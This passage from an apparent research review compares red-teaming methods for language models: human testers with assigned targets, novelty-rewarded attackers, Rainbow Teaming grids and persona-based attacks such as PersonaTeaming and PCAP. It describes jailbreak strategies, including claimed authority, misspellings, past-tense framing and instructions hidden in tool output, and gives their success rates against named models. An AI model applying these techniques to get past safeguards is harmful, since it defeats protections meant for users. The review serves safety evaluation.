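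A pharmacy's AI assistant might similarly do well on questions about ibuprofen and on questions about children, but badly on questions about ibuprofen for children with asthma. A tester exploring freely could find this mistake by chance. To learn that the combination is especially risky, though, the pharmacy needs to know how often the assistant fails on other combinations, and free testers are unlikely to try them equally often. The pharmacy could get equal numbers without personas by using a spreadsheet to assign testers combinations of medicine and customer.

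STAR's testers also found problems outside their assigned targets. Among attacks on demographic groups, 26–29% broke the assigned rule, depending on whether the tester belonged to the group, while 35–41% broke at least one rule. If both figures cover the same conversations, roughly 6–15% broke only rules the tester wasn't told to attack. Testers had to report such failures at the end of each conversation, a requirement that other exercises could easily copy.

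### Does it matter who attacks and who judges?

Weidinger and colleagues suspected that people know the stereotypes about their own group best and so might attack more effectively. They therefore assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders.

| Result | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
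| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech dialogues judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Stereotype dialogues judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Attackers who belonged to the group did not succeed significantly more or less often than outsiders. The p-values imply a margin of error of very roughly six or seven percentage points, so either side could still have a modest advantage. Group members might also have found different failures from outsiders while succeeding equally often, but nobody sorted the failures by cause to check.

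Group membership did affect how people judged the model's responses. Group members were more likely than outsiders to say that the model had broken a rule, and the difference was significant for hate speech. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced statement, and they more often excused a response because it contained a disclaimer.

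The overall size of this difference is unclear because the final version of *STAR* contains conflicting figures. For both rules combined, group members judged that the model had broken a rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the text, 39% in the main table and 38% in an appendix. Outsiders flagged about 41% of cases for each rule, and the combined rate must lie between the two separate rates, so 30% can't be right and even 39% looks slightly low. The true gap is probably around 5 percentage points, rather than the 15 that the text implies.

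Annotators disagreed a good deal, whichever group they belonged to. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, and a third person added a rating if the first two differed by at least two points. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counted as promoting them. Others blamed the tester when the model followed the rule at first but later broke it under pressure.

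Testers with roles may well produce more stories and tricks of this kind than free testers do. If so, a comparison of the two groups could depend on how strict the judges are about fiction, and a pharmacy should settle that question before it counts anything. The people in STAR also actually belonged to the groups in question, so their results can't show whether someone who only imagines being a member would notice the same things.

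### More recent exercises

Organisers have continued to assign targets. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in late 2024, the Singapore government agency IMDA had more than 350 people from nine countries test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next edition, which brought together over 80 people from 14 countries and targeted leaks of private data from AI applications instead. Changing the target between rounds prevents one topic from dominating for years, although each round still covers only one.

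The US government's pilot programme ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) gives testers both targets and suggested procedures. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* sets three harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. Testers try to get one application to reveal television spoilers, another to suggest recipes containing an ingredient the user can't eat, and a third to give false travel information. They receive a few strategies for each task, such as fill-in-the-blank questions for the spoilers. They also have some freedom within each task, as the orientation encourages them to explore unusual situations that the written rules don't cover.

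Two features of ARIA would suit a comparison of assigned roles with free exploration. It measures the number and types of vulnerabilities as well as the success rate, and it includes field tests, in which people use the applications under conditions that mimic ordinary life. Organisers could check whether red-teamers found the problems these users ran into. STAR's comparison with flagged conversations suggests that red-teamers often miss such problems.

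Some prompts look innocent but lead AI image generators to produce unsafe or biased pictures. People are good at inventing such prompts because they understand cultural associations that automated tools miss. In a Google DeepMind study, *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,748 prompts written by people and identified the strategies behind them. They then used a program to generate many more prompts from those strategies, for wider coverage.

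Tests of this method used three collections of human-written attack prompts, including one from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find prompts that cause image generators to produce unsafe pictures. The expanded collections covered about 20 times as many places and demographic groups on average, and their attacks were about as effective as the human-written ones.

That is a large gain, but it doesn't mean 20 times as many failure modes. If an image generator gives every foreign doctor the same demeaning appearance, prompts about 20 countries will expose the same failure 20 times. But STAR's results on race and gender show that a model can treat some groups worse than others, in which case the extra prompts would reveal something new. The method also depends on people finding the strategies first, so the larger collection would still lack any strategy that none of them thought of.

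Whoever chooses the targets can have blind spots as well. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use collections of red-teaming prompts. They concluded that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Stakeholder perspectives might help fill these gaps, because a perspective such as "worried parent" supplies context that a target such as "unsafe dosing" lacks. This inference from the interviews is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

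### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these exercises randomly assigned people to either play roles or explore freely. Roles don't seem to be a standard part of human red-teaming. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events. They found that most exercises gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour and then analyse the results.

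In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues included 38 human exercises that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. They wrote that nobody had tested whether role-play affects how much harmful behaviour red-teamers elicit. In their own experiment, they gave instructions from five human exercises to AI attackers, and they say that such simulations can't replace research with people. Eleven practitioners tried *PersonaTeaming*, but they had AI-written suggestions as well as personas, so their results can't be attributed to role-play alone.

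STAR shows that the experiment is feasible. Its program already generated random instructions, so the researchers could have added a version that said only "find anything harmful" and another that described an attacker. If testers exploring freely succeed in 26% of conversations, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 31% would require about 1,300 conversations under each arrangement, or roughly 250 hours of testing at STAR's pace. STAR collected more than three times the total needed for both.

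The real number would be higher, because conversations by the same person tend to resemble one another, and STAR's testers averaged 37 conversations each. A role can also linger in a tester's mind, so the experimenters would have to keep each person in one arrangement throughout. They would need to recruit enough people that a few unusually good testers couldn't decide the result, and then pay for blind sorting of the failures by cause.

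## How do automated red-teamers find varied failures without roles?

An AI attacker can send more prompts in an hour than a team of people could send in a month, but many of them may be nearly identical. Researchers have found several ways to make the attacks more varied without assigning the attacker a role. Roles are useful only if they add to what these methods already achieve.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

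Many automated attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to write prompts similar to those a judge model has already scored highly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that once an attacker has found a few prompts that work, training keeps reinforcing them and gives it no incentive to look for others. Sending one successful prompt a hundred times earns the same reward as finding a hundred different ones.

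The arithmetic of a common training method shows why. In Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Each attack's credit is:

(its own result − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a credit of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same credit whether they are four separate ideas or four copies of one.

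Tava trained a mid-sized attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, against a small target, Phi-4-mini, and regularly retrained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 test requests and calculated the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, the attackers in three separate runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety, while their success rates against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

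Variety rose before it fell in two of the runs, and in one it reached 1.66 times its starting level, so a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite conclusion. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the reported margins of error less reliable, but the close agreement between the runs is reassuring.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examined why attacks become less varied. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes succeeded 10–15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures, so repetition makes sense for an attacker whose only goal is to succeed. Continually retraining the target to refuse the attacks slowed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. At iteration 12 of 24, attackers had kept 89% of their variety against a retrained target, but only 50% against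 an unchanged one. A pharmacy that fixes the failures from one round before starting the next might therefore get more varied attacks as well as a safer assistant.

### Why many copies of a model have similar ideas

Developers can avoid this kind of training by asking a language model for many attacks, but models tend to repeat ideas too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an experiment in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The answers supposedly formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

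Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea rather than two. Of 750 answers, 80.5% used a river. Others used a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the original study exaggerated the problem by treating an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Answers to the same question share a subject and often a style, so even pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, passed that threshold 20–32% of the time. In the original study, 61% of pairs passed it under one setting intended to increase variety. Models therefore seem to repeat ideas, but less than the raw similarity scores suggest. People also compare time to a river,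 and nobody knows whether they would repeat ideas less than models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most submissions came from AI.

They also tested whether different instructions would help. Telling the models to be a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety. But when another model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas (a count that gives less weight to rare ones) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. As with Dumas and Dunbar's student poets, a higher score for unusual language doesn't show that the role produced a wider range of ideas.

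AI agents also repeat one another's decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

The formula for a team's coverage assumes that its AI testers work independently. If the three generalists who together found 65.7% of the failures had always made the same choices, they would have found only 30%. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, so running a free explorer a hundred times may produce much less than a hundred times the variety of a single run.

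### Rewarding novelty

Curiosity-driven red-teaming, a method developed by Hong and colleagues, stores every prompt the attacker writes during training. It rewards each new prompt for drawing a harmful response and for differing from the stored prompts in both wording and embedding. The attacker also receives a small bonus for being less predictable and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. When it repeats a successful attack, the novelty reward shrinks, so a different attack can earn a higher total reward.

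Hong and colleagues compared their curious attacker with one rewarded only for success, one also rewarded for drawing varied responses, and models given only instructions or examples. When the task was to extend film reviews so that the target would continue them with toxic text, the curious attacker succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers but wrote more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, it was also more successful. Hong and colleagues think wider exploration helped in those tests because successful prompts were harder to find.

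Their most striking result was that a tiny attacker model, with 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid them. But in all four examples in their main text, the target treats a harmless question as nonsensical, once by denying that college football is a real activity. These replies are odd and some are insulting, but they look like one failure mode.

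The novelty reward also becomes weaker over time. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, point out that comparing a prompt with the whole history lets an attacker repeat an unusual prompt almost for free. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts about painkillers and then asks about loyalty cards. If the new prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each old one, its average similarity is 0.1. After the attacker has sent 16 copies, the average similarity for the next copy is still only 0.114:

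(1,000 × 0.1 + 16 × 1) ÷ 1,016 = 0.114

Zhao and colleagues instead compared each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours. In this example, the similarity would rise from 0.1 to 1 once all 16 were copies of the prompt, so the attacker would have to try different prompts.

DiveR-CT also stopped rewarding the attacker for more harmful responses once the average harmfulness score reached a chosen level, so the attacker could concentrate on variety. At success rates of about 87–89%, the average embedding distance between successful attacks was 0.03 for an attacker rewarded only for success, 0.36 for the curious attacker and 0.38 for DiveR-CT. Most of the gain by this measure therefore came from having a novelty reward at all. DiveR-CT had a clearer advantage in the wording of its attacks, with a diversity score of 0.75 compared with 0.57 for the curious attacker.

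### Giving the attacker goals as well

OpenAI researchers combined a novelty reward with assigned goals in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes a varied list of goals and a test for each one. For the pharmacy, a goal might be to get the assistant to recommend a double dose, and the test would check whether its answer does so. The attacker earns rewards for passing the test and for staying close to a sample attack on that goal.

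In the fuller version, the attacker makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. Two attacks can have different goals but use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each attack's embedding that reflected the goal, so the distance between embeddings would mostly measure style.

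The methods were tested on getting GPT-4 Turbo to produce unsafe text. The table shows average results, and higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and sample attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
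| Goals, with a reward for new attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, with a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained model produced the most varied attacks, but almost none of them worked. Setting goals and rewarding new attempts recovered some of that variety, with a modest drop in success. The curiosity result is unreliable because its success rate varied by 42 percentage points either side of the average across three trained attackers. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity-based attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their diversity score.

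The assigned goals influenced the attacks less than the table suggests. The researchers found that attacks achieved their assigned goals 15% of the time for the attacker trained with goals and sample attacks, and 3% of the time for the two that made repeated attempts. Half of the reward for a successful attack came from a general filter for unsafe text, and the attackers had largely learned to trigger the filter and ignore the goal.

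In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in material the target model would read, such as the output of another program, and success depended only on the test for the assigned goal. The trained attackers succeeded 32–42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model. The tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests an assigned goal has little influence on a trained attacker unless the attacker's reward depends on it. STAR's human testers, whose pay didn't depend on success, mostly followed their instructions about what to attack.

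*CoFiBreak* (2026) improves on these rewards by rewarding an attacker for using different strategies over several turns of conversation and for varying the content within a strategy. Against frontier models, the attacker found 1.6–2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. This result is more useful than a greater distance between prompts, though two strategies may still exploit the same weakness. The reward also relies on a fixed list of strategies, so it can't count a new kind of strategy as new.

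Novelty rewards also remain hard to tune. In one test from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training and raised it on unfamiliar kinds. But when the researchers added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed for reasons they couldn't explain, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding.

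### Filling a grid

Another approach is to list the kinds of attack in advance and search for a good example of each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. The program repeatedly takes a prompt from one cell, has a language model rewrite it for another, and sends the result to the target. If a judge finds the response more harmful than the one produced by that cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces it.

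A grid for the pharmacy might have just two risks and two styles. Suppose each cell starts with a weak prompt, and the judge scores responses from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. (*Rainbow Teaming*'s judge actually compares two responses directly, but scores make the steps easier to follow.)

| Risk | Misspelling | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Private orders | 0.1 | 0.6 |

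The search might then go like this:

1. The program takes the best prompt, in which someone claims to be a nurse to see a customer's order, and rewrites it to ask for an unsafe dose. The new prompt scores 0.7, so it replaces the prompt that scored 0.1.
2. The program rewrites that prompt with misspellings. It scores 0.4 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.2.
3. The program turns the misspelt prompt into a request for private orders from someone who claims authority. It scores 0.5, which doesn't beat 0.6, so the program discards it.

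| Risk | Misspelling | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Private orders | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An attacker rewarded only for success would now concentrate on the prompt that scored 0.7. The grid keeps the other prompts too, and the program chooses weak cells more often, so it will probably work on misspelt requests for private orders next.

Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one risk may need only small changes to work for another. *Rainbow Teaming* did better than a version that wrote each prompt from scratch and one that only rewrote prompts within their own cells. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in its grid worked against each of two small Llama models.

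Samvelyan and colleagues also compared *Rainbow Teaming* with PAIR, which refines an attack after each response, on 100 specified harmful behaviours. According to one judge, *Rainbow Teaming* elicited 41 and PAIR 11, although PAIR had twice as many prompts. According to the benchmark's own judge, *Rainbow Teaming* elicited seven and PAIR one. The gap between the judges' totals for *Rainbow Teaming* was larger than the gap between the two methods under either judge.

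A full grid may still contain very few failure modes. In the pharmacy's example, three of the four prompts may work only because they include the same claim to be a nurse. If so, one fix would defeat the attacks in all three cells. Samvelyan and colleagues had this problem and added a filter that rejected any prompt too similar to the one it came from. The filter lowered the prompts' success rate from 99% to 92% but raised their diversity score from 0.21 to 0.58. However, it can also remove near-identical prompts that work in every cell, which are good evidence of a single weakness that affects many risks.

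A search can find a successful attack in every cell and still miss others in the same cells. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse attacks from 12 completed grids, and the success rate of prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran *Rainbow Teaming* again on the retrained model, with the same risks and styles, it found new prompts and reached a success rate of 39%.

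*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) addressed this by keeping every prompt in a cell that scores above 0.6. If the pharmacy's program later found another request for an unsafe dose that scored 0.65, *Rainbow Teaming* would discard it because the cell already holds a prompt that scored 0.7, while *RainbowPlus* would keep both.

Against one model, *RainbowPlus* collected 10,418 prompts and *Rainbow Teaming* collected 100. These counts are a poor measure of variety because *Rainbow Teaming*'s grid could hold only 100 prompts. When Dang and colleagues kept only the best prompt in each *RainbowPlus* cell, the two programs' diversity scores were about equal on most of the models.

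*RainbowPlus* did have much higher success rates, such as 87% compared with 54% in one test, but the older program may have been at a disadvantage. It succeeded only 36–47% of the time against a Llama 3.1 model, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues had reported 92% for a similar model. They had used a model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite prompts, while the comparison in *RainbowPlus* used one with 3 billion.

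In a wider comparison on 12 target models, *RainbowPlus* had an average success rate of 81%, compared with 77% for the best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4.1 Nano, however, *RainbowPlus* succeeded on 6% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5%. Most of the 12 were small open models that are now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how *RainbowPlus* would perform against current models. Researchers still use it as a standard point of comparison, as Deng and colleagues did in their tests of personas.

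### Dividing the target among agents

Developers can assign each AI agent a different part of the system to test, rather than a different kind of attack. Agents looking for security flaws in software, for example, can each search a different file or section of code, which makes hundreds of them less likely to report the same bug. Anthropic uses this approach in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The company says its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

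Those totals don't show whether dividing the code helped, but in August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison with agents that had more freedom. In one arrangement, agents running Mythos Preview each worked independently on an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents received identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They could choose where to look, post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

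| Arrangement | Vulnerabilities found | Tokens used | Found per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents with assigned sections | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Free agents with a shared forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |

The free agents found about three times as many vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which are a rough measure of effort. But roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories where the assigned agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

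Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the free agents missed nine of the 21 that the assigned agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. On these figures, a company that could use only one arrangement would probably choose the free agents, but the small overlap is a good reason to use both.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assigning targets, because the free agents could also communicate and ran for much longer. They also built tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, so they partly created their own assignments. The forum may have been essential for this, since agents that can't see one another's work are likely to make the same choices. The model also mattered a lot. A similar group running another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 41 vulnerabilities.

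Anthropic tried assigning roles in the game-building test. It told some groups to form particular teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and gave others a chief executive who assigned the work. Neither arrangement made much difference, and the games were bad in every case. This is weak evidence about roles in red-teaming, because agents building a game have to combine their work, while agents searching for bugs mostly don't.

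An automated auditing agent tests a model's behaviour by holding long conversations with it or giving it tasks, often in simulated situations. There may be no files to divide among the agents, but developers can divide this work by scenario. To test the pharmacy's assistant, one agent could run a week of repeat prescriptions, another could handle a product recall, and a third could simulate a night when the order system is down. A set of scenarios is less complete than a list of files, because nobody can list every situation in which customers will use the assistant.

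### Where each method stops

Curiosity-driven red-teaming and DiveR-CT are forms of free exploration that reward novelty. Nobody has to list the harms in advance, but the attacker can only learn to find failures that its judge detects. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their judge with one that covered more topics, DiveR-CT found attacks related to cybersecurity, which it hadn't found before. A pharmacy whose judge detects only toxic language could reward its attacker heavily for novelty and still never learn that its assistant recommends adult doses for children.

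Grids and divided code are target assignments, and *Rainbow Teaming* adds a procedure for moving between targets. These assignments ensure that the unpopular parts of a list get examined, but they can't reach a risk that nobody listed. Half of the free agents' findings lay outside the core directories, which shows how much an assignment can exclude. Agents that each concentrate on one component may also miss vulnerabilities that depend on several.

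Beutel and colleagues' method combines the two approaches by giving the attacker a goal and rewarding it for finding new ways to achieve it. A language model can write the goals, so people don't have to. But models tend to describe time as a river, and if their ideas about misbehaviour overlap in the same way, many goals in a list of 200 may be variations on one idea.

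## Do personas and narrower instructions help automated red-teamers?

Giving an AI attacker a new persona for each attack might stop it from returning to the same ideas. Deng and colleagues tested this by adding personas to RainbowPlus, which already rewrites prompts to fit a grid of risks and attack styles.

### How PersonaTeaming chooses a persona

*PersonaTeaming* starts from seed prompts, up to 150 harmful requests taken from the public collection HarmBench, and uses GPT-4o to rewrite each one as a particular person might put it. The researchers wrote four personas by hand. Two are experts, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, whose descriptions list skills and motives. The other two, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, are ordinary users described by details such as age, religion, politics and wealth.

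A company may not know which personas it needs, so the program can also write its own:

1. GPT-4o writes a new persona that might be good at attacking with the seed prompt.
2. GPT-4o scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well they suit the prompt. It considers their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they offer an unusual angle.
3. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. In a tie it keeps the new one, which helps to prevent a single persona from taking over.
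4. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt as that persona would.

Suppose a seed prompt asks the pharmacy's assistant to release sleeping tablets early, and the current persona, the yoga instructor, scores 0.3 for how well she suits the prompt. GPT-4o invents a carer who collects medicines for several patients and scores her at 0.8, so the carer replaces the yoga instructor. If the next seed prompt asks for a customer's address, GPT-4o might invent a courier, who would replace the carer if he scored at least as high as she did for that prompt.

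These scores are GPT-4o's guesses. The program doesn't use the results of earlier attacks to choose a persona, so it can keep choosing one that sounds suitable no matter how often that persona fails.

### Results on six models

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, tested the method only on GPT-4o, with 2,000 attacks per condition. It reported that every persona added to RainbowPlus raised the attack success rate. The 2026 version added five target models: GPT-4o mini, two Qwen models and two Gemini models. The table shows averages over all six. Its last column counts the models on which each kind of persona beat plain RainbowPlus.

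| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Success rate | Diversity score | Models with higher success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 | – |
| Political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 | 6 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 | 6 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 | 2 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 | 1 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 | 5 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 | 3 |

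The two fixed ordinary-user personas, the mother and the yoga instructor, both had lower average success than plain RainbowPlus, and the mother also had a lower diversity score. GPT-4o was the only one of the six targets on which both personas helped, so the 2025 claim depended on the choice of target.

The two fixed experts raised success on every model but made the prompts more alike, probably because of their shared vocabulary. The loss of variety may be larger than the table suggests, because Deng and colleagues' variety scores for individual models average about 0.54 for the revisionist and 0.50 for the strategist, lower than the published averages of 0.580 and 0.553.

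Generated expert personas clearly improved both attack success and diversity, and the researchers recommend them as the best compromise. Generated ordinary users had the highest diversity score, but they produced seven more successes per thousand attacks, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The grid still mattered. When the researchers removed it and used only generated personas, the expert personas' success rate fell to 0.190 and their diversity score to 0.510, below plain RainbowPlus. Generated ordinary users did even worse, with diversity scores of only 0.10 on one Qwen model and 0.09 on one Gemini model, meaning their prompts shared about nine words in ten. A team that replaced its list of targets with personas could end up with less variety.

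### What made the expert personas succeed?

The instructions for rewriting a prompt as a persona also told GPT-4o to "think outside the box" and produce something creative, so the persona was not the only difference from plain RainbowPlus. Dumas and Dunbar's experiment with imagined poets had a similar problem. In the RainbowPlus comparison, the ordinary-user personas provide a partial check. GPT-4o received the same encouragement when it wrote as the yoga instructor, but the success rate with that persona was below the baseline. The experts' advantage must therefore come mostly from something in their descriptions.

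Deng and colleagues suggest that motives and goals raise success, while details of everyday life raise diversity. The averages fit this explanation, but the two kinds of persona also differ in other ways. The strategist's description lists psychological manipulation, targeted misinformation and the exploitation of social tensions among his skills. These are attack methods, and GPT-4o might have used them just as well from a plain list without the persona.

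The ordinary users may also have asked for things that a model can reasonably provide. In one attack that counted as a success, the mother wanted a convincing argument for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Some people would call the answer political advocacy rather than a failure. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded.

### Practitioners who wrote their own personas

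The 11 industry practitioners who tried the interactive version of *PersonaTeaming* wrote their own personas, and GPT-4o rewrote prompts to match. Ten wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually mentioning their hobbies, jobs or where they grew up. Their third-person personas focused on expertise. One participant invented a spy who spoke three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow.

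Participants were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when the persona was written as "I". One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The only participant who never wrote in the first person preferred fictional characters for much the same reason. A pharmacy might therefore learn more by asking what a fraudster called Jake would try than by telling a tester "you are a fraudster". Deng and colleagues suggest that distance from the persona might also protect testers who spend their days with disturbing material, though it may make their prompts less like those of real users. They based these findings on what participants did and said, and didn't measure how far the same person would go in the first person and in the third.

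The study can't show that personas made the practitioners better at red-teaming. Everyone first spent ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, then ten minutes with a menu of risks and attack styles, and then thirty minutes with personas. By the last session they had practised and seen examples of attack styles, and they had three times as long to work. They may also have been tired. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order could have inflated participants' performance with personas, and call for an experiment that varies the order.

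People who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while people who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). The researchers conclude that refining prompts is probably more productive than writing new personas. But the causation could be reversed, since testers may keep editing an attack that nearly works and try a new persona when they are making no progress.

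With only 11 participants, one person can also change a correlation a good deal. The paper reports that the participant who wrote the most personas had no successes, but it also describes that participant getting past the model's safeguards. A tester who edits one prompt nine times may just find the same failure several times.

### Six attackers searching at once

Researchers at IBM and Trinity College Dublin gave personas to a different kind of attacker. They started from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method that searches through variations on a prompt. In each round, an attacking model writes three new versions of every prompt it has kept. A filter removes those that have drifted off topic, and a judge scores the target's responses to the rest out of 10. The ten best prompts go into the next round. The search stops when a response scores 10 or after ten rounds.

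In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) ran six of these searches in parallel, each with its own persona. A model rewrote the harmful goal to suit the persona's life. Each persona also received two strategy cards, each describing a way of attacking, such as setting a request in the past or misspelling words, with examples. All the personas are attackers of doubtful morality. One is a 60-year-old transport manager from Peru who once smuggled antiquities, secretly funds rebel groups and keeps a parrot that imitates diplomatic speeches.

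The researchers tried to get GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to comply with 50 harmful goals, using five models in turn as the attacker. The yield in the table is the number of working prompts per 100 queries to GPT-OSS 120B, calculated from the published averages.

| Attacker | Goals achieved, plain search | Goals achieved, PCAP | Queries per goal, plain | Queries per goal, PCAP | Yield, plain | Yield, PCAP |
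|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 97.3% | 56 | 90 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 98.7% | 37 | 169 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 98.0% | 69 | 136 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 30 | 88 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 99.3% | 53 | 99 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

PCAP achieved more goals than the plain method with every attacker. But PCAP ran six searches per goal and succeeded if any of them found a working prompt, while the plain method ran only one.

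A fairer rival would repeat the plain search. Suppose Llama could run it up to three times for each goal, stopping after the first success. If the runs were independent, 42.3% of goals would need a second run and 17.9% a third, so the average cost would be:

56 × (1 + 0.423 + 0.179) ≈ 90 queries

Three runs would use the same resources as PCAP, and if they were independent, Llama would achieve about 92% of the goals (1 − 0.423³). It would probably achieve fewer in practice, because some goals would fail in every run. PCAP's 97.3% therefore does look better than the result of repeated runs.

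For Granite 3.3 8B, the same calculation favours repeating the plain search. Up to two searches would achieve 98.7% of goals with about 41 queries each, a quarter of what PCAP needed for the same result. Even if the true success rate is well below 98.7%, the personas were an inefficient way to improve this attacker. A companion paper by Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, reaches a similar conclusion by projecting the plain search's yield with Granite 3.3 8B onto larger budgets. With personas, Llama beats that projection and Mixtral roughly matches it, while both Granite models fall short. The paper advises using few personas with weaker attackers, which tend to produce redundant prompts.

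The instructions also differed in that the plain method tells the attacker to aim for a reply that opens with a set phrase of agreement. Morasso and colleagues found that this line limited PCAP's attacks and removed it, but they seem to have left it in the plain version. When PCAP still included the line, Granite 3.3 8B achieved 81.2% of the goals as the attacker, fewer than with the plain search. The other four attackers still did better with PCAP than with the plain search, with Llama at 96.6%. The line therefore doesn't explain most of PCAP's advantage, although Granite's result shows that removing it can matter more than adding six personas.

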